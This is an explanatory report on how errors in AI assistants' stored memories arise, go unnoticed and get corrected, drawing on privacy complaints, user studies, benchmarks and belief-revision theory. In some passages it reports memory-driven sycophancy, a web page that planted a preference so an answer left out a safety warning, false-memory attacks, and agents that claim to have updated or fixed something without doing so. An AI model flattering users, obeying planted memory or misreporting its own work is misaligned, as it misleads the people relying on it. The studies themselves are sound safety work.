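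The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation on health records that came into force in 2025 and applies in stages, is meant to make this right easier to use. The proposal that Hägglund and colleagues analysed would have countries ensure that people can "easily request rectification online". An online request is quicker to make, but somebody still has to consider it. Nordic patients have been able to read their records online for years, but only a minority try to get errors corrected. Sweden also let patients add comments to their records, but the feature was removed in 2022 because of technical problems.

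### False statements by ChatGPT

A right to rectification depends on the organisation being able to find and change the error. The Austrian privacy group noyb has tested this with two complaints about ChatGPT. It announced the first, on behalf of an unnamed public figure, in *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024). Max Schrems of noyb confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the public figure. ChatGPT kept getting his date of birth wrong, and OpenAI told him it couldn't correct the error.

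OpenAI did offer to filter or block answers about him, but according to heise online's *ChatGPT*, it couldn't block the date without blocking all other information about him. This is like switching off an assistant's whole memory to remove one entry. CPO Magazine points out that OpenAI's privacy policy invited people to request corrections but warned that "technical complexities" might prevent them.

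noyb filed the second complaint in Norway in March 2025, after ChatGPT invented a story in which a Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, murdered two of his children and tried to murder the third. The Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* reports that OpenAI has since updated its model to correct the claim. In *AI hallucinations*, noyb argues that the false information may still be in the system and that Holmen can't be sure it is gone unless OpenAI retrains the model. He has the output he wanted, at least for now, but can't complete the checking step of a correction.

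Neither complaint has produced a known ruling. The Austrian regulator decided in September 2024 that the Schrems case wasn't its responsibility alone. The case reached a complaint-handling unit at Ireland's Data Protection Commission in January 2025, and noyb's case page, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, still listed it as pending that December. The Irish regulator has also taken the lead on Holmen's complaint. noyb still listed that complaint as pending in November 2026, 20 months after filing it, with no new entry since June 2025.

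A separate Dutch case shows why the first step, finding the data, is so hard. In June 2023 a person asked OpenAI for a copy of all the personal data it had used to train its models. According to the Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), OpenAI replied that its training data aren't organised by person or indexed like a search engine's. It could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, and found no trace of this person's, but it said such a search couldn't find every mention of someone. It promised to filter the person's verified details out of future training. The regulator closed the case in May 2025 because the person had stopped replying.

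An agent's memory store avoids the worst of this because the software files entries under a user's account and can list them. A user who can open that list and delete "User is vegetarian" doesn't need to invoke Article 16. Her position would be closer to the Dutch complainant's if her assistant kept a synthesised summary and showed her only a high-level view of it. She could ask the company to remove a claim about her, but she couldn't check whether anything else in the memory still depended on it.

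## Noticing that an agent's memory is wrong

A user who can delete "User is vegetarian" from her assistant's memory first has to know that the entry exists and is wrong. Until then, correction cost doesn't affect what she does, because she isn't deciding whether to correct it.

Noticing an error late can also make it not worth fixing. In the earlier example, fixing the error is no longer worthwhile for the former vegetarian once only 14 of the 18 expected uses remain, so she has three uses in which to notice it. At the one-in-60 rate borrowed from Wikipedia's readers, which is a rough guide at best, her chance of noticing in time is about 5%. Halving the correction cost would give her ten uses but raise the chance only to 15%.

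### How a wrong belief stays out of sight

*Operative Contexts* distinguishes what an agent has stored from its "operative context", the information that actually guides an action. It uses the term "silent contextual misalignment" for cases where outdated, uncertain or wrongly scoped information guides an action without this being visible. The former vegetarian, for example, might get an accurate list of eight good restaurants in Lisbon, all of them meat-free. To notice the error, she would have to wonder why the list has no steakhouse, and then suspect the memory rather than the search results.

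Recall tests miss this kind of failure, since an agent that remembers her old diet perfectly would pass. The paper proposes stress tests of other abilities, including revising a belief when evidence conflicts with it, applying a belief only within its scope, and preserving uncertainty about it.

Sometimes an agent reveals a wrong belief only by taking it for granted, as in "Since you don't eat meat, try the place by the river." In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026), simulated users talked to support agents over 80 sessions. More than a third of the replies from agents with memory carried forward a detail from an earlier session. The users mostly let such remarks pass, and the session summaries sometimes recorded unconfirmed details that the agent had introduced. A wrong belief can therefore grow stronger when the user says nothing.

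Most of the details were right, and the simulated users corrected a substantial share of the wrong ones. In a pilot, eight real people also mostly did not challenge the agent's remarks. But Kaneko and colleagues had asked them not to state personal details, so some may have noticed a mistake without mentioning it.

Memory can also make answers more agreeable, which gives users less reason to question them. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) tested agents for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The agents failed 19.3% of the time without memory and roughly 37.5–44.9% of the time with it.

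### Errors that show only as something missing

A user with an attached garage asks her assistant where to set up a generator out of the rain. A safe answer includes a warning about carbon monoxide. If the assistant leaves the warning out, every sentence in its answer can still be true, so checking those sentences would not show her that anything is missing.

*Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) tested five models on 100 everyday decisions like this one, changing only what the assistant remembered about the user. The table gives the share of answers that two other models agreed had left out at least one critical piece of information.

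| Model | Without the preference | With "Prefers short, simple answers" in memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% |

With the preference in memory, between 78% and 96% of the incomplete answers contained no sign that anything was missing. The worst example came from a harsher version, in which a web page had planted a preference for very short answers without warnings. Gemini's whole answer to the generator question was "Under an eave or awning." With the ordinary preference, the same model included a warning about distance in a 23-word answer, so a short answer can still be safe.

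The stored belief in these cases may well be true. A user who once asked for shorter answers could read "Prefers short, simple answers" in her memory list, agree with it, and never connect it with a warning she didn't receive. The error is that the agent applies the belief too broadly, and she can't see that from the entry itself.

Models also write such entries on their own. In one test, a user remarked during an unrelated chat that she got anxious and was hopeless with numbers and forms. Five models recorded this as a general trait in 78–100% of cases, and four of them then left out critical information more often when answering on other subjects. The remark may not be the main cause, because when Cahyono compared these answers with answers given after the same chat without the remark, the increase was clear for only one model.

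Some questions have no single right answer, such as whether to take the train or fly with two young children. The models almost always set out the trade-off when memory held nothing about the user's preferences, but when it held a preference for short answers, Gemini simply picked an option in 38% of such cases. A user who gets a clear recommendation may not realise that the assistant has weighed her priorities for her.

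Telling a model to flag anything it leaves out makes these gaps easier to notice. In a test where the user also asked for a simple answer, this instruction cut Gemini's silent omissions from 54% of answers to 5%. The share of answers missing something critical fell only from 68% to 58%, but a user who knows an answer is incomplete can ask for the rest.

### Good answers from a poor memory

Users who judge an agent's memory by the answers they get can easily overrate it. *MEMAUDIT* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested what an agent's memory store reveals about a user separately from how well the agent helps the user. Each of the 50 simulated users had 31 hidden facts, such as a preference for blunt feedback or an early experience that still affected the user's decisions. The agent then helped with tasks designed to bring these facts out without naming them.

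Afterwards, a language model tried to reconstruct each fact from the agent's memory alone, and another model scored the attempts from 0 to 1. The models did this with the whole memory and again with only the five entries that the system's own search returned for each fact. Comparing the scores helps separate facts the system never stored from facts it stored but its search missed.

| Memory system | Tasks completed | Recovery from the whole store | Recovery through search |
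|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 99.9% | 0 | – |
| A-Mem | 99.9% | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Full transcripts | 99.9% | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Mem0 | 99.9% | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Mem-T | 99.9% | 0.13 | 0.47 |

The agent with no memory completed as many tasks as the others, and its simulated users were almost as pleased with it. A user who judged an agent only by whether it gave her the help she asked for couldn't have told whether it had a moderate memory or none. But the tasks were mostly unrelated and took two or three turns on average, so users could supply whatever the agent needed. Users would probably notice gaps in memory sooner in work that depended on an earlier session.

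Mem-T scored low in the whole-store column for a different reason. Its store didn't fit into the reading model's context. After only 31 tasks, it had written 471 entries per user, averaging about 1,000 characters each, or roughly 80,000 words, the length of a novel. A person with full access to such a store would be unlikely to read it.

The method mainly detects what is missing or hard to find, and is less useful for measuring how many stored beliefs are false. It also needs a list of true facts to compare with the memory, which is why Ma and colleagues had to invent their users. A real user already knows the facts, so an assistant could show her what a reader would conclude about her from its memory and let her mark the mistakes, without making her read every entry.

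### Why few people look

Some users don't know that they can check what an agent remembers. In the interviews for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), people described inaccurate memories, but some didn't know there were tools for managing memories. Other users may not expect to find entries they didn't ask for. Zaman and Hoque quote OpenAI's memory FAQ from around February 2026, which told users, "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers". A user who took this to mean that ChatGPT saved only what she asked it to would have no reason to look for the 95% of entries that ChatGPT initiated itself.

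Users who check an agent's memory may still miss errors, because they can't spot a mistake in an entry they aren't shown. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, gave made-up personal details to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, then questioned the assistants to find out what they had kept. On average, the memory that users could see contained about 20% fewer kinds of detail than the assistants held.

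In *MemoSync*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 software developers who regularly used coding agents on several projects, and went through their conversation logs, instruction files and stored memories with them. Eleven rarely inspected individual memory entries, and ten checked the memory only after results had gone wrong. Developers should be better placed than most people to notice wrong memories, since they have the skills to inspect an agent's files and are quickly affected when its code is wrong. One developer opened the memory list of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, during the interview and found over a thousand lines, many of them details of how past jobs had run.

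None of the 12 maintained the memory continuously, because their main aim was to finish the task at hand. This is a reasonable way to save effort, but it catches only errors that produce visibly bad results. A missing warning or a needlessly narrow list of options wouldn't prompt anyone to check.

People who did look at an agent's memory often couldn't connect what they found with what the agent had done. Nine said they could see the store but not which entries the agent had chosen for a task. Seven had asked the agent to repeat what it remembered, so they had to rely on its own account. Eleven couldn't tell whether the agent had used, ignored or misapplied a particular entry. One developer noticed that the agent hadn't followed an instruction and asked why. The agent apologised and promised to fix the problem, then made the same mistake again.

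### Showing the memory while the agent uses it

Zhang and colleagues built MemoSync, an interface that lets developers manage an agent's memory during their normal work. Before the agent starts, MemoSync proposes new entries for approval and points out old ones that conflict or look out of date. It then lists the entries the agent plans to use and the expected purpose of each, and the developer can add or remove entries. The agent cites entries as it acts on them, and the developer can stop it.

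At the end, a separate model call checks whether the agent followed each entry. In the paper's worked example, an online shop has a rule to store prices in whole cents. The agent enters 12.5 instead of 1250 for a $12.50 order. The check marks the rule as violated and shows the developer where, even though the agent never mentioned the rule.

The trial had 132 participants, 44 in each of three groups, and all had used AI coding tools before. Each participant built parts of an apartment-rental site and a car-rental site with the same coding agent. One group used MemoSync. Another had automatic memory, which updated without users' approval. Participants in that group could read a summary and request changes but couldn't edit entries directly. The third group had a static text file that both they and the agent could read and edit.

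| Average result | MemoSync | Automatic memory | Static file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task score, as a share of the maximum | 59.8% | 47.7% | 51.1% |
| Memory alignment (content) | 88.0% | 77.6% | 66.2% |
| Monitoring accuracy (content) | 93.6% | 87.1% | 76.2% |
| Monitoring actions, such as opening an entry | 70.3 | 7.3 | 8.7 |
| Control actions, such as editing an entry | 25.3 | under 1 | under 1 |

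Memory alignment is how closely the stored entries matched what the participant wanted the agent to remember, and monitoring accuracy is how well the participant knew what the agent did remember. MemoSync had significantly higher task scores than both automatic memory and the static file (p < .001). Its alignment of content was also significantly higher (p = .002 against automatic memory and p < .001 against the static file).

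The study's main alignment measure also counted whether each entry had the right scope, such as one project or all of them. On that measure MemoSync scored 69.0% against 50.0% for the static file (p = .005), but its lead over automatic memory wasn't significant (p = .101). The study therefore gives good evidence that MemoSync beats automatic memory on the content of entries, but only weak evidence that it does so on their scope. The two projects were similar, so a rule carried from one to the other rarely did harm, which may have hidden a benefit.

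MemoSync users inspected the memory eight to ten times as often as the others, but the study found no difference in reported workload, ease of use or time spent on the tasks. A further test ruled out a workload difference larger than medium-sized. MemoSync used 30% fewer tokens than automatic memory and 19% fewer than the static file, including the tokens spent on its own checks.

For comparison, the agent scored about 50% when it worked alone, with no memory and no human help. Participants with automatic memory scored slightly lower. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this difference statistically, but there is no sign that memory nobody supervised improved the work.

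### Whether better noticing explains the gain

An exploratory analysis by Zhang and colleagues suggests that MemoSync users had better-aligned memories mainly because they knew more about what the memories contained. Higher monitoring accuracy accounted for an alignment gain of about 20 percentage points over the static file (95% confidence interval 9 to 31). The gain over automatic memory was 11 points, but the interval (0.01 to 21.5) barely excluded zero. Better control over how the agent applied the memory explained none of the gain. Control scores averaged about 90% or more in every group, which left little room for improvement.

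This fits the idea that noticing is the harder part, but the two scores are less independent than they look. The questionnaire showed participants only entries that really were in memory, so the right answer for monitoring accuracy was always 5 on a five-point scale. For alignment of content, participants also rated each entry out of 5, based on how well it matched what they wanted. Someone who liked the system and gave high marks throughout would score well on both. MemoSync users had also approved many of the entries, so they were likely to recognise and agree with them.

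The task scores don't have this problem, because they came from tests of the finished software. But MemoSync also selected and stored information differently, and its users were already ahead in the first session. The higher scores could come partly from better memories, whether or not anyone looked at them. The trial didn't directly test whether users notice errors, which would require planting false entries and counting how many people caught them.

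In the week-long deployment, nine developers used MemoSync on their own projects, and some of them caught errors. One wrote a paper while the agent worked, and came back to find that the final check had flagged an entry the agent hadn't followed. The developer said that in the old workflow, "I would have just moved on and missed this deviation." Another saw the agent cite a wrong entry and stopped it at once. Before MemoSync, this developer had found such problems hard to spot in long logs.

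Six of the nine let the agent work for longer stretches later in the week. They may have had good reason to trust it, or they may have been getting used to it and checking less. Some also wanted fewer confirmations. One thought a plainly stated preference should go straight into memory, and another wanted the system to fix the errors it found without waiting for approval.

### The burden of reading

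Making memory visible may only replace one job with another. The user no longer has to guess what the agent has stored, but she has to read it all. The trial supports this concern for long files. Participants with the static file could read every word, yet they knew the memory's contents worst. One developer in the deployment had previously kept a file of more than 2,000 lines, which was almost impossible to review in full.

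With MemoSync, users read much less at a time. In the worked example, the developer sees six entries just before the agent uses them, each with a note on what it is for. Judging whether "User is vegetarian" should affect tonight's restaurant search is easier than finding that line among a thousand others. The workload results suggest that people can do many of these small checks without feeling overburdened.

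But the agent then decides which entries the user sees. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people who rely on automated aids tend to miss problems the aids don't flag. An entry that looks harmless can also pass every check. A user might approve the entry "Prefers short, simple answers" and then ask about her generator, and the final check would confirm that the assistant had followed the entry.

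The trial also provides little evidence about how long people would keep checking. It took about two hours, and participants were paid and had to pass attention tests. After each session, a questionnaire asked them to rate every entry in the memory, so all three groups had to read their memories even if they wouldn't have chosen to. MemoSync users performed about 96 monitoring and control actions, more than one every minute and a half. Someone asking for dinner ideas is unlikely to do that, and even the developers in the deployment, who had working software at stake, were asking for fewer interruptions within a week.

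### Whether the agent can notice for itself

Users would have less to check if agents caught their own errors. An October 2026 test suggests that this depends on whether the agent still has the evidence behind a belief. *Don't Lose the Thread* (Zhu, Liang et al., 2026) describes an agent that keeps a plan and a list of verified facts while it works on a long research task. When its context gets cluttered, it can clear the conversation and continue from these notes. The researchers altered the notes at different points in tasks that the agent had otherwise completed successfully.

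When Zhu and colleagues changed the plan just after the agent had written it, the agent followed the false plan to the end because it had no evidence yet to compare the plan with. When they changed a fact several steps after the agent had found it, the agent often noticed, because the search results that had established the fact were still in the conversation. When they changed a fact from before the agent cleared its conversation, the agent never recovered. They describe these outcomes without giving rates, so the test doesn't show how often an agent would catch an error in practice.

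An assistant with persistent memory starts most sessions like the agent that has just cleared its conversation. Zhu and colleagues suggest storing a pointer from each fact to its evidence, so that the agent can look it up again. This could expose an entry that misreports what the user said, but it wouldn't help with an entry that was right when it was stored and is now out of date. If a user has stopped being a vegetarian, the old conversation would still confirm that she was one.

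## What it takes to correct an assistant's memory

Suppose the former vegetarian has worked out why her restaurant lists never include a steakhouse, and wants ChatGPT to stop treating her as a vegetarian. OpenAI describes several ways to do this on its help page. She can tell ChatGPT in conversation that the information is out of date. She can open the memory summary and type a correction in a text field, or highlight the sentence about her diet and correct it. If she has the older list of saved memories, she can edit the entry. The options she sees depend on her plan, region and device.

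### Changing a fact and removing it

Changing what the summary says about her diet takes about six steps, including a test in a new chat. Removing the fact altogether takes nearly twice as many, because it may be stored in several places.

| What she does | Steps to change the fact | Steps to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Open Settings, then Personalization, then Memory | 3 | 3 |
| Find the statement in the summary, then correct or delete it | 2 | 2 |
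| Delete any separate saved memory | – | 1 |
| Find and delete the chat where she first mentioned it | – | 1 |
| Look through other chats, including archived ones | – | 1 |
| Look through files she has stored in ChatGPT | – | 1 |
| Look through connected apps, such as Gmail | – | 1 |
| Ask for a restaurant in a new chat | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 11 |

The count understates the work in the second column, since looking through other chats counts as one step but could mean reading a hundred of them. Deleting a chat also deletes everything else in it. If she never said she was vegetarian and ChatGPT inferred it from a request for a lentil recipe, she has to guess which chat to delete.

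A user who corrects ChatGPT's memory summary may not need to remove anything. But ChatGPT can also draw on past chats, so an old message saying "I'm vegetarian" remains available to it after she makes the correction. It is also hard for her to check whether the correction worked. OpenAI warns that deletions and updates can take time to spread through the system, so a meat-free list five minutes later doesn't prove that the correction failed. Checking the summary isn't conclusive either, because it leaves things out.

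Some of the controls do less than their names suggest. "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to the information less often, but leaves the original source in place. If the belief still affected her restaurant lists, she would have lost the remark that might have alerted her to it. "Delete and turn off memory" deletes everything the summary shows, including the correct parts. If she turns memory on again, ChatGPT may create new memories from the chats she kept.

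A list of sources below an answer can shorten the search for what to correct. It may show the chat, file or saved memory that ChatGPT used, and the user can open it, delete it or mark it as not relevant. But the list doesn't always show everything that shaped the answer. The easiest time to correct an entry is probably when ChatGPT saves it, while the conversation is still open. However, Zaman and Hoque found in their own trials that the "memory updated" notice doesn't appear every time.

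In the earlier example, a fix had to take less than about six minutes to be more worthwhile than adding "I eat meat" to each request. Correcting one sentence in the summary probably takes less time than that, but going through old chats, files and apps probably takes more.

### Claude, Gemini and instruction files

In August 2026 Anthropic redesigned the memory of its assistant Claude. *What should AI forget?* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that users now see what Claude remembers as a set of topics they can edit. Ordinary chats share this memory with Cowork, where Claude carries out longer tasks. A wrong belief from a chat can therefore affect Cowork too, though the user should need to correct it only once.

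*Hidden in Memory* (2026), a study of attacks that plant false memories, describes the tool Claude used before the redesign, which had commands to view, add, remove and replace entries. Claude was strongly instructed to use the tool before confirming any change. This is a sensible precaution because a model can easily say it has updated its memory without doing so.

Xu and colleagues report that Google tells users of Gemini, its assistant, that to remove a fact they may need to delete the relevant chats and also disconnect the app the information came from, because either can keep supplying it. Gemini's chats may be easier to clean up than ChatGPT's. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026), a paper on erasing what chatbots remember, notes that Gemini lets users delete individual prompts, so they can remove one remark without losing the rest of the conversation.

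Coding agents often take standing instructions from a text file in the project. Correcting the file takes about four steps: opening it, finding the line, changing it and saving. The user edits the text directly, with no hidden summary in between, but finding the line gets harder as the file grows. *Memory Isn't Learning* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a developer's instruction file for Claude that began as a project overview and passed 500 lines as he added a rule after each failure. Claude also kept its own notes in separate files, so the same rule could be in two places.

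### Asking the assistant to do it

Most people don't seem to start with the settings menu when they want an assistant to forget something. Xu and colleagues gave 15 regular AI users a working chat assistant with 12 saved memories and eight earlier conversations. Each participant sent a prepared message containing sensitive information, then imagined not wanting the assistant to keep it.

| What participants did | Number |
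|---|---|
| Asked the assistant to forget or delete the information | 7 |
| Found the memory controls | 3 |
| Deleted the conversation | 2 |
| Something else, or nothing clear | 3 |

The researchers built the assistant, and someone who uses ChatGPT every day may know its menus better than the participants knew this assistant's. But the participants had all previously wanted an AI to forget something, so they had more reason than most people to have learned about memory controls.

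People who asked the assistant to forget something often weren't sure it had. One participant asked it to forget a phone number, received confirmation, and then tested it by asking for the number. The assistant said it didn't remember, but the number was still visible in the chat, and the participant said, "I don't believe it." Another had deleted things twice without any notice that they were gone. In a separate survey of 146 people, some said they had done nothing because they didn't know what would work.

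A correction made in conversation also leaves the mistake on record. Barry and Hines (2026) point out in *Mutable Transcripts* that current chat systems add the correction as a new message instead of revising what came before. In sample conversations they analysed, an average of 71% of the text was out of date by the end. A system that later builds memories from such a conversation has to work out which statements still hold.

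It isn't clear how reliably an assistant forgets information when a user asks it to. OpenAI says users can ask ChatGPT to forget a saved memory, but *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* reports that asking ChatGPT to forget information doesn't remove it. Both may be right, because deleting a saved memory doesn't delete the original chat.

*HEAMS* (2026), a benchmark for memory systems, reports far worse results for edit requests. It uses 164 pairs of questions, one asked before the requested change and one after, and a system succeeds on a pair only if it answers both correctly. Mem0, Letta, HippoRAG and MilaMem answered 73–91% of the questions correctly before the change, but each succeeded on only four to six pairs. A model with the history in its context instead of a memory system succeeded on one. Since that model had no memory store, the difficulty must lie partly in applying the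 change or in how strictly the test is scored. These figures are therefore a poor guide to how often a simple correction fails in ChatGPT or Claude.

### How much a saved claim matters

*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* looks at corrections in more detail using its benchmark, PASB, which tests what happens when a user makes a dubious claim in one session and asks a related question in the next. In one task, the user insists that throwing belongings away is never right and recommends a method called "Sentimental Archiving". The agent saves this in its profile of the user. In the next session, the user asks for a decluttering guide for a client, and the agent tells the client to catalogue every item.

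PASB has 1,600 tasks made from 100 claims. Each claim comes in four forms, such as a passing opinion or a procedure for future tasks, and the user brings it up in four ways, such as all at once or in fragments during small talk. The first session has five user messages. The researchers then erase the conversation and open a new session with three neutral questions, so the agent can carry the claim forward only through its notes. They ran the tasks on 16 models in both Hermes and OpenClaw.

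Another language model scored every answer from 1 to 5 on four criteria: whether it sided with the claim, used it in its reasoning, treated it as fact, or stretched it further than the user had. A score of 3 or more on any of the three answers counted as a failure on that criterion, and the overall failure rate is the average across the four. On 50 tasks that people also scored, the model's scores were within one point of theirs 88% of the time, but a one-point difference can turn a pass into a failure.

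The failure rate was 68.1% when the agent had saved the claim and 35.6% when it hadn't. The second figure is well above zero because, even without notes, the content of the new question may lead a model to answer in line with the claim.

The agents chose what to save, so the 32.5-point gap can't all be attributed to saving. An agent that finds a claim convincing may be more likely both to save it and to repeat it. *AI Memory Benchmarks Favor Recall, but Products Need Precision*, a blog post, makes this objection to an earlier version of PASB with 12 models. The current paper partly answers it. The gap was 28.4 points among runs of the same task and 25.3 points within the same pairing of model and framework, so differences between tasks or models explain only a small part of the gap.

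Agents often made a claim sound more certain when they saved it. In 38.8% of runs, the note gave the claim more authority than the user had given it, and in 25% it omitted that the claim came from the user. When one user argued that bankruptcy is a strategic "reset button", OpenClaw, running a Qwen model, recorded this as part of the user's business background and philosophy. To find that error, the user would have to notice that a paragraph about their background included a passing opinion.

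Newer models failed much less often overall. In Hermes, the failure rate fell from 70.8% with GPT-5.5 to 15.2% with GPT-6 Sol. But across the newest models from four developers, the failure rate was still 40.8% with a saved claim, compared with 16.8% without one, so correcting the notes remains worthwhile.

### What corrections changed

The researchers tested corrections on one model, MiniMax-M3. In one test, the user used two turns between the sessions to ask the agent to correct or delete its note. In others, before the agent could save the claim, it received either a mild warning or a strong instruction against doing so. The last row of the table gives the failure rate in runs where the agent hadn't saved the claim. The shares of claims left after editing are calculated from the paper's figures.

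| Intervention | Hermes: claims in notes | Hermes: failures | OpenClaw: claims in notes | OpenClaw: failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8% | 35.3% | 23.6% | 36.5% |
| Two turns of editing afterwards | 17% | 29.9% | 18% | 30.9% |
| Mild warning beforehand | 20.8% | 33.6% | 21.0% | 34.3% |
| Strong instruction beforehand | 14.2% | 29.3% | 13.9% | 29.9% |
| Runs with no saved claim | 0 | 30.0% | 0 | 32.6% |

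Two turns of editing brought failures down to about the level of runs with no saved claim, even though roughly three quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes. Deleting the others can't account for this. If x is the failure rate in Hermes when a claim has been saved, then

0.228x + 0.772 × 30.0 = 35.3

which gives x ≈ 53%. Removing a quarter of the saved claims should therefore have lowered the overall rate by about 0.25 × 0.228 × (53 − 30), or 1.3 points. It fell by 5.4.

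Editing must also have changed how the agent used the remaining notes. Perhaps the agent kept the claim but added that the user had withdrawn it. PASB detects saved claims partly by looking for shared words, so it might still count a note such as "User no longer thinks decluttering is destructive" as a saved claim. A user who opened the file would also see the claim and might wrongly conclude that her correction had failed.

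The strong instruction worked about as well as editing, and the notes agents still wrote were less likely to overstate the claim. But the user has to know in advance which claim the agent shouldn't save. She can know this about an opinion she is about to voice, but not about a preference the agent will infer from a recipe request.

Telling the agent to treat every note as unverified worked best. When the next session stayed on the same subject, this instruction cut failures from 36.3% to 27.8% in Hermes and from 37.9% to 29.4% in OpenClaw. PASB doesn't measure how the instruction affects accurate notes, and it might lead the agent to doubt those too, such as a note about a nut allergy.

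Correcting the notes worked better than taking the claim back in conversation, but only MiniMax-M3 was tested. It saved about 23% of the claims, while Gemini 3.1 Pro saved 72.8% in Hermes. A model that saves three times as much may also respond differently when a user asks it to edit. Differences of about a point between rows of the table could easily be chance.

The timing also helped. The user corrected the claim right after the first session, before the agent had used it or built anything on it, and already knew there was something to correct. The former vegetarian might not start correcting the agent's memory until months later, when her old diet is also in meal plans and shopping lists.

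### Students who asked for revisions

SAMI, an agent at Georgia Tech, shows that people ask for corrections when they can see the mistake. It reads online students' introductory posts, extracts details such as hobbies and locations, and suggests classmates with something in common. Its replies name what the students share, so a student whose city is recorded wrongly has a good chance of noticing. *A Metacognitive Architecture for Correcting LLM Errors in AI Agents* (Kim, Islam and Goel, 2026) reports that over ten semesters and more than 11,000 users, students "frequently requested" changes to what SAMI had stored.

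They don't say how many students asked for corrections. They sorted 32 issues from the project's records into types, including invented details, missed details, misread details and facts that had changed, such as a move from Chicago to Seattle. Issues in a software project aren't equivalent to student requests, so dividing 32 by 11,000 wouldn't give a correction rate.

Kim and colleagues then built a system to handle such requests. It works out which part of SAMI's process caused the problem, looks up the student's original post and stored details, classifies the error, changes the stored details and explains each step to the student. They tested it on 20 cases they constructed from real student data. It changed the stored details correctly in 18 and got everything right in 15.

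The failures came mainly from corrections that were too short. "It's ML for Trading" didn't give the system enough information, but "It's Machine Learning for Trading, not just Machine Learning" did. In a preliminary check, all 20 cases succeeded when the feedback was more detailed. Adding a few words takes a student very little effort, if she knows the system needs them. The system also had trouble when one message corrected two different kinds of detail.

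### Corrections saved and then ignored

An agent can save a correction to memory and still not change what it does. Meiklejohn built an app with Claude and repeatedly found it making changes directly to the main version of the code, without the usual review. The first time, Claude didn't save a lesson. He describes it later saving a note not to do this, then doing it again in the same session. By his count, the memory had prevented "zero" mistakes.

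He could hardly have counted them, since a rule that works produces no incident to notice. His account dates from March 2026, and newer models may follow their notes more reliably. But it describes a kind of failure that editing the memory can't fix, because the note was already accurate and Claude could read it.

Users of AI companions have had similar trouble. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), an interview study, describes one user's role-play in which about two years passed and a character's school grades improved, but the AI went back to treating the character as a poor student. Another user had to tell the AI that a romantic episode in a character's past "does not exist". A third said explicit corrections could help.

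### How often users correct memories

No published study seems to measure how often people correct an assistant's memory in everyday use, or how long it takes them. *AI Memory Benchmarks Favor Recall, but Products Need Precision* points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google haven't released figures on how often users correct or delete memories.

The donated ChatGPT histories come closest, but they aren't enough to answer the question. Dash and colleagues counted 84 explicit requests from 25 people, but their search words included both "remember" and "forget", so the total mixes new facts with removals. The search would miss a correction like "I don't eat fish any more", which contains none of the search words, and any correction that a user made in the settings menu without mentioning it in a chat.

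Figures on effort are just as scarce. The participants Xu and colleagues observed rated ordinary memory controls at a median of 4 on a nine-point scale of mental effort. But most never found the controls, so the score is weak evidence of how much effort a finished correction takes. The MemoSync trial counted edits, but its participants were paid and worked under observation.

Individual cases suggest that the effort varies widely. The same blog post describes a Mem0 user who accumulated 10,134 memories in 32 days. After a manual clean-up, 224 were left, and only 38 of those had needed no changes. Reading every entry once, at only five seconds each, would have taken about 14 hours. When ChatGPT kept applying an outdated dietary preference for weeks, the blogger chose a quicker solution and turned its memory off.

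Companies that run assistants could fill much of this gap from their own records. They could count corrections, time them from the opening of the memory page to the last edit, and check how often someone corrects the same belief twice. Repeat corrections would give a rough estimate of s, the chance that a fix lasts. The 70% used for s in the vegetarian example was an assumption, and no one has measured s for any real product.

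## Errors that survive in what was built on them

A fix may fail later because the agent has already used the wrong belief. By the time the former vegetarian deletes "User is vegetarian", her assistant may have written a meat-free shopping list, summarised her tastes and set up a standing order for tofu. Deleting the entry removes none of these. If the assistant later updates its summary from the shopping list, it may conclude again that she eats no meat. A false statement returns to a patient's notes in a similar way once somebody has copied it.

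Common memory systems do little about this. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them, including Mem0 and A-Mem, by deleting or correcting entries that other records depended on, or by changing the software tools that the entries described. Between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected records stayed available to the agent, depending on the system and the change.

### Recording the reasons for a belief

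AI researchers were working on this problem long before language models. In 1979 Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, a program that stores the reasons for each belief as well as the belief itself. Doyle (1992), in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, writes a reason as

(I, O, c)

In each reason, I is the list of beliefs that must be present for the reason to apply, O is the list of beliefs that must be absent, and c is the conclusion. The program keeps a conclusion only if valid reasons connect it to basic beliefs without forming a circle. Without this rule, "She likes tofu" and "She buys tofu" could support each other after the evidence for both was gone.

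Suppose the assistant has two basic beliefs. F, which is wrong, is that the user is vegetarian. S is that she finds the steakhouse near her office too loud. The assistant has drawn three conclusions:

| Conclusion | Recorded reasons | When F goes |
|---|---|---|
| A: Leave meat off the weekly shopping list | F | Withdrawn |
| B: Budget $60 a week for groceries | A | Withdrawn |
| C: Don't suggest the steakhouse near her office | F, and separately S | Kept |

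In Doyle's notation the reasons are ({F}, {}, A), ({A}, {}, B), ({F}, {}, C) and ({S}, {}, C). Withdrawing F leaves A without a valid reason, and withdrawing A then leaves B without one. C loses the reason that depends on F but keeps the one that depends on S. The program can compute all this from the recorded reasons, without any knowledge of diets.

Deleting only F would have left A and B in place. Deleting everything F had influenced would also have removed C, and the assistant might then have sent her to a restaurant she dislikes.

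The list O holds exceptions. If the reason for A is ({F}, {a guest eats meat}, A), the program drops the meat-free list when a meat-eating guest is expected and restores it afterwards, without changing F.

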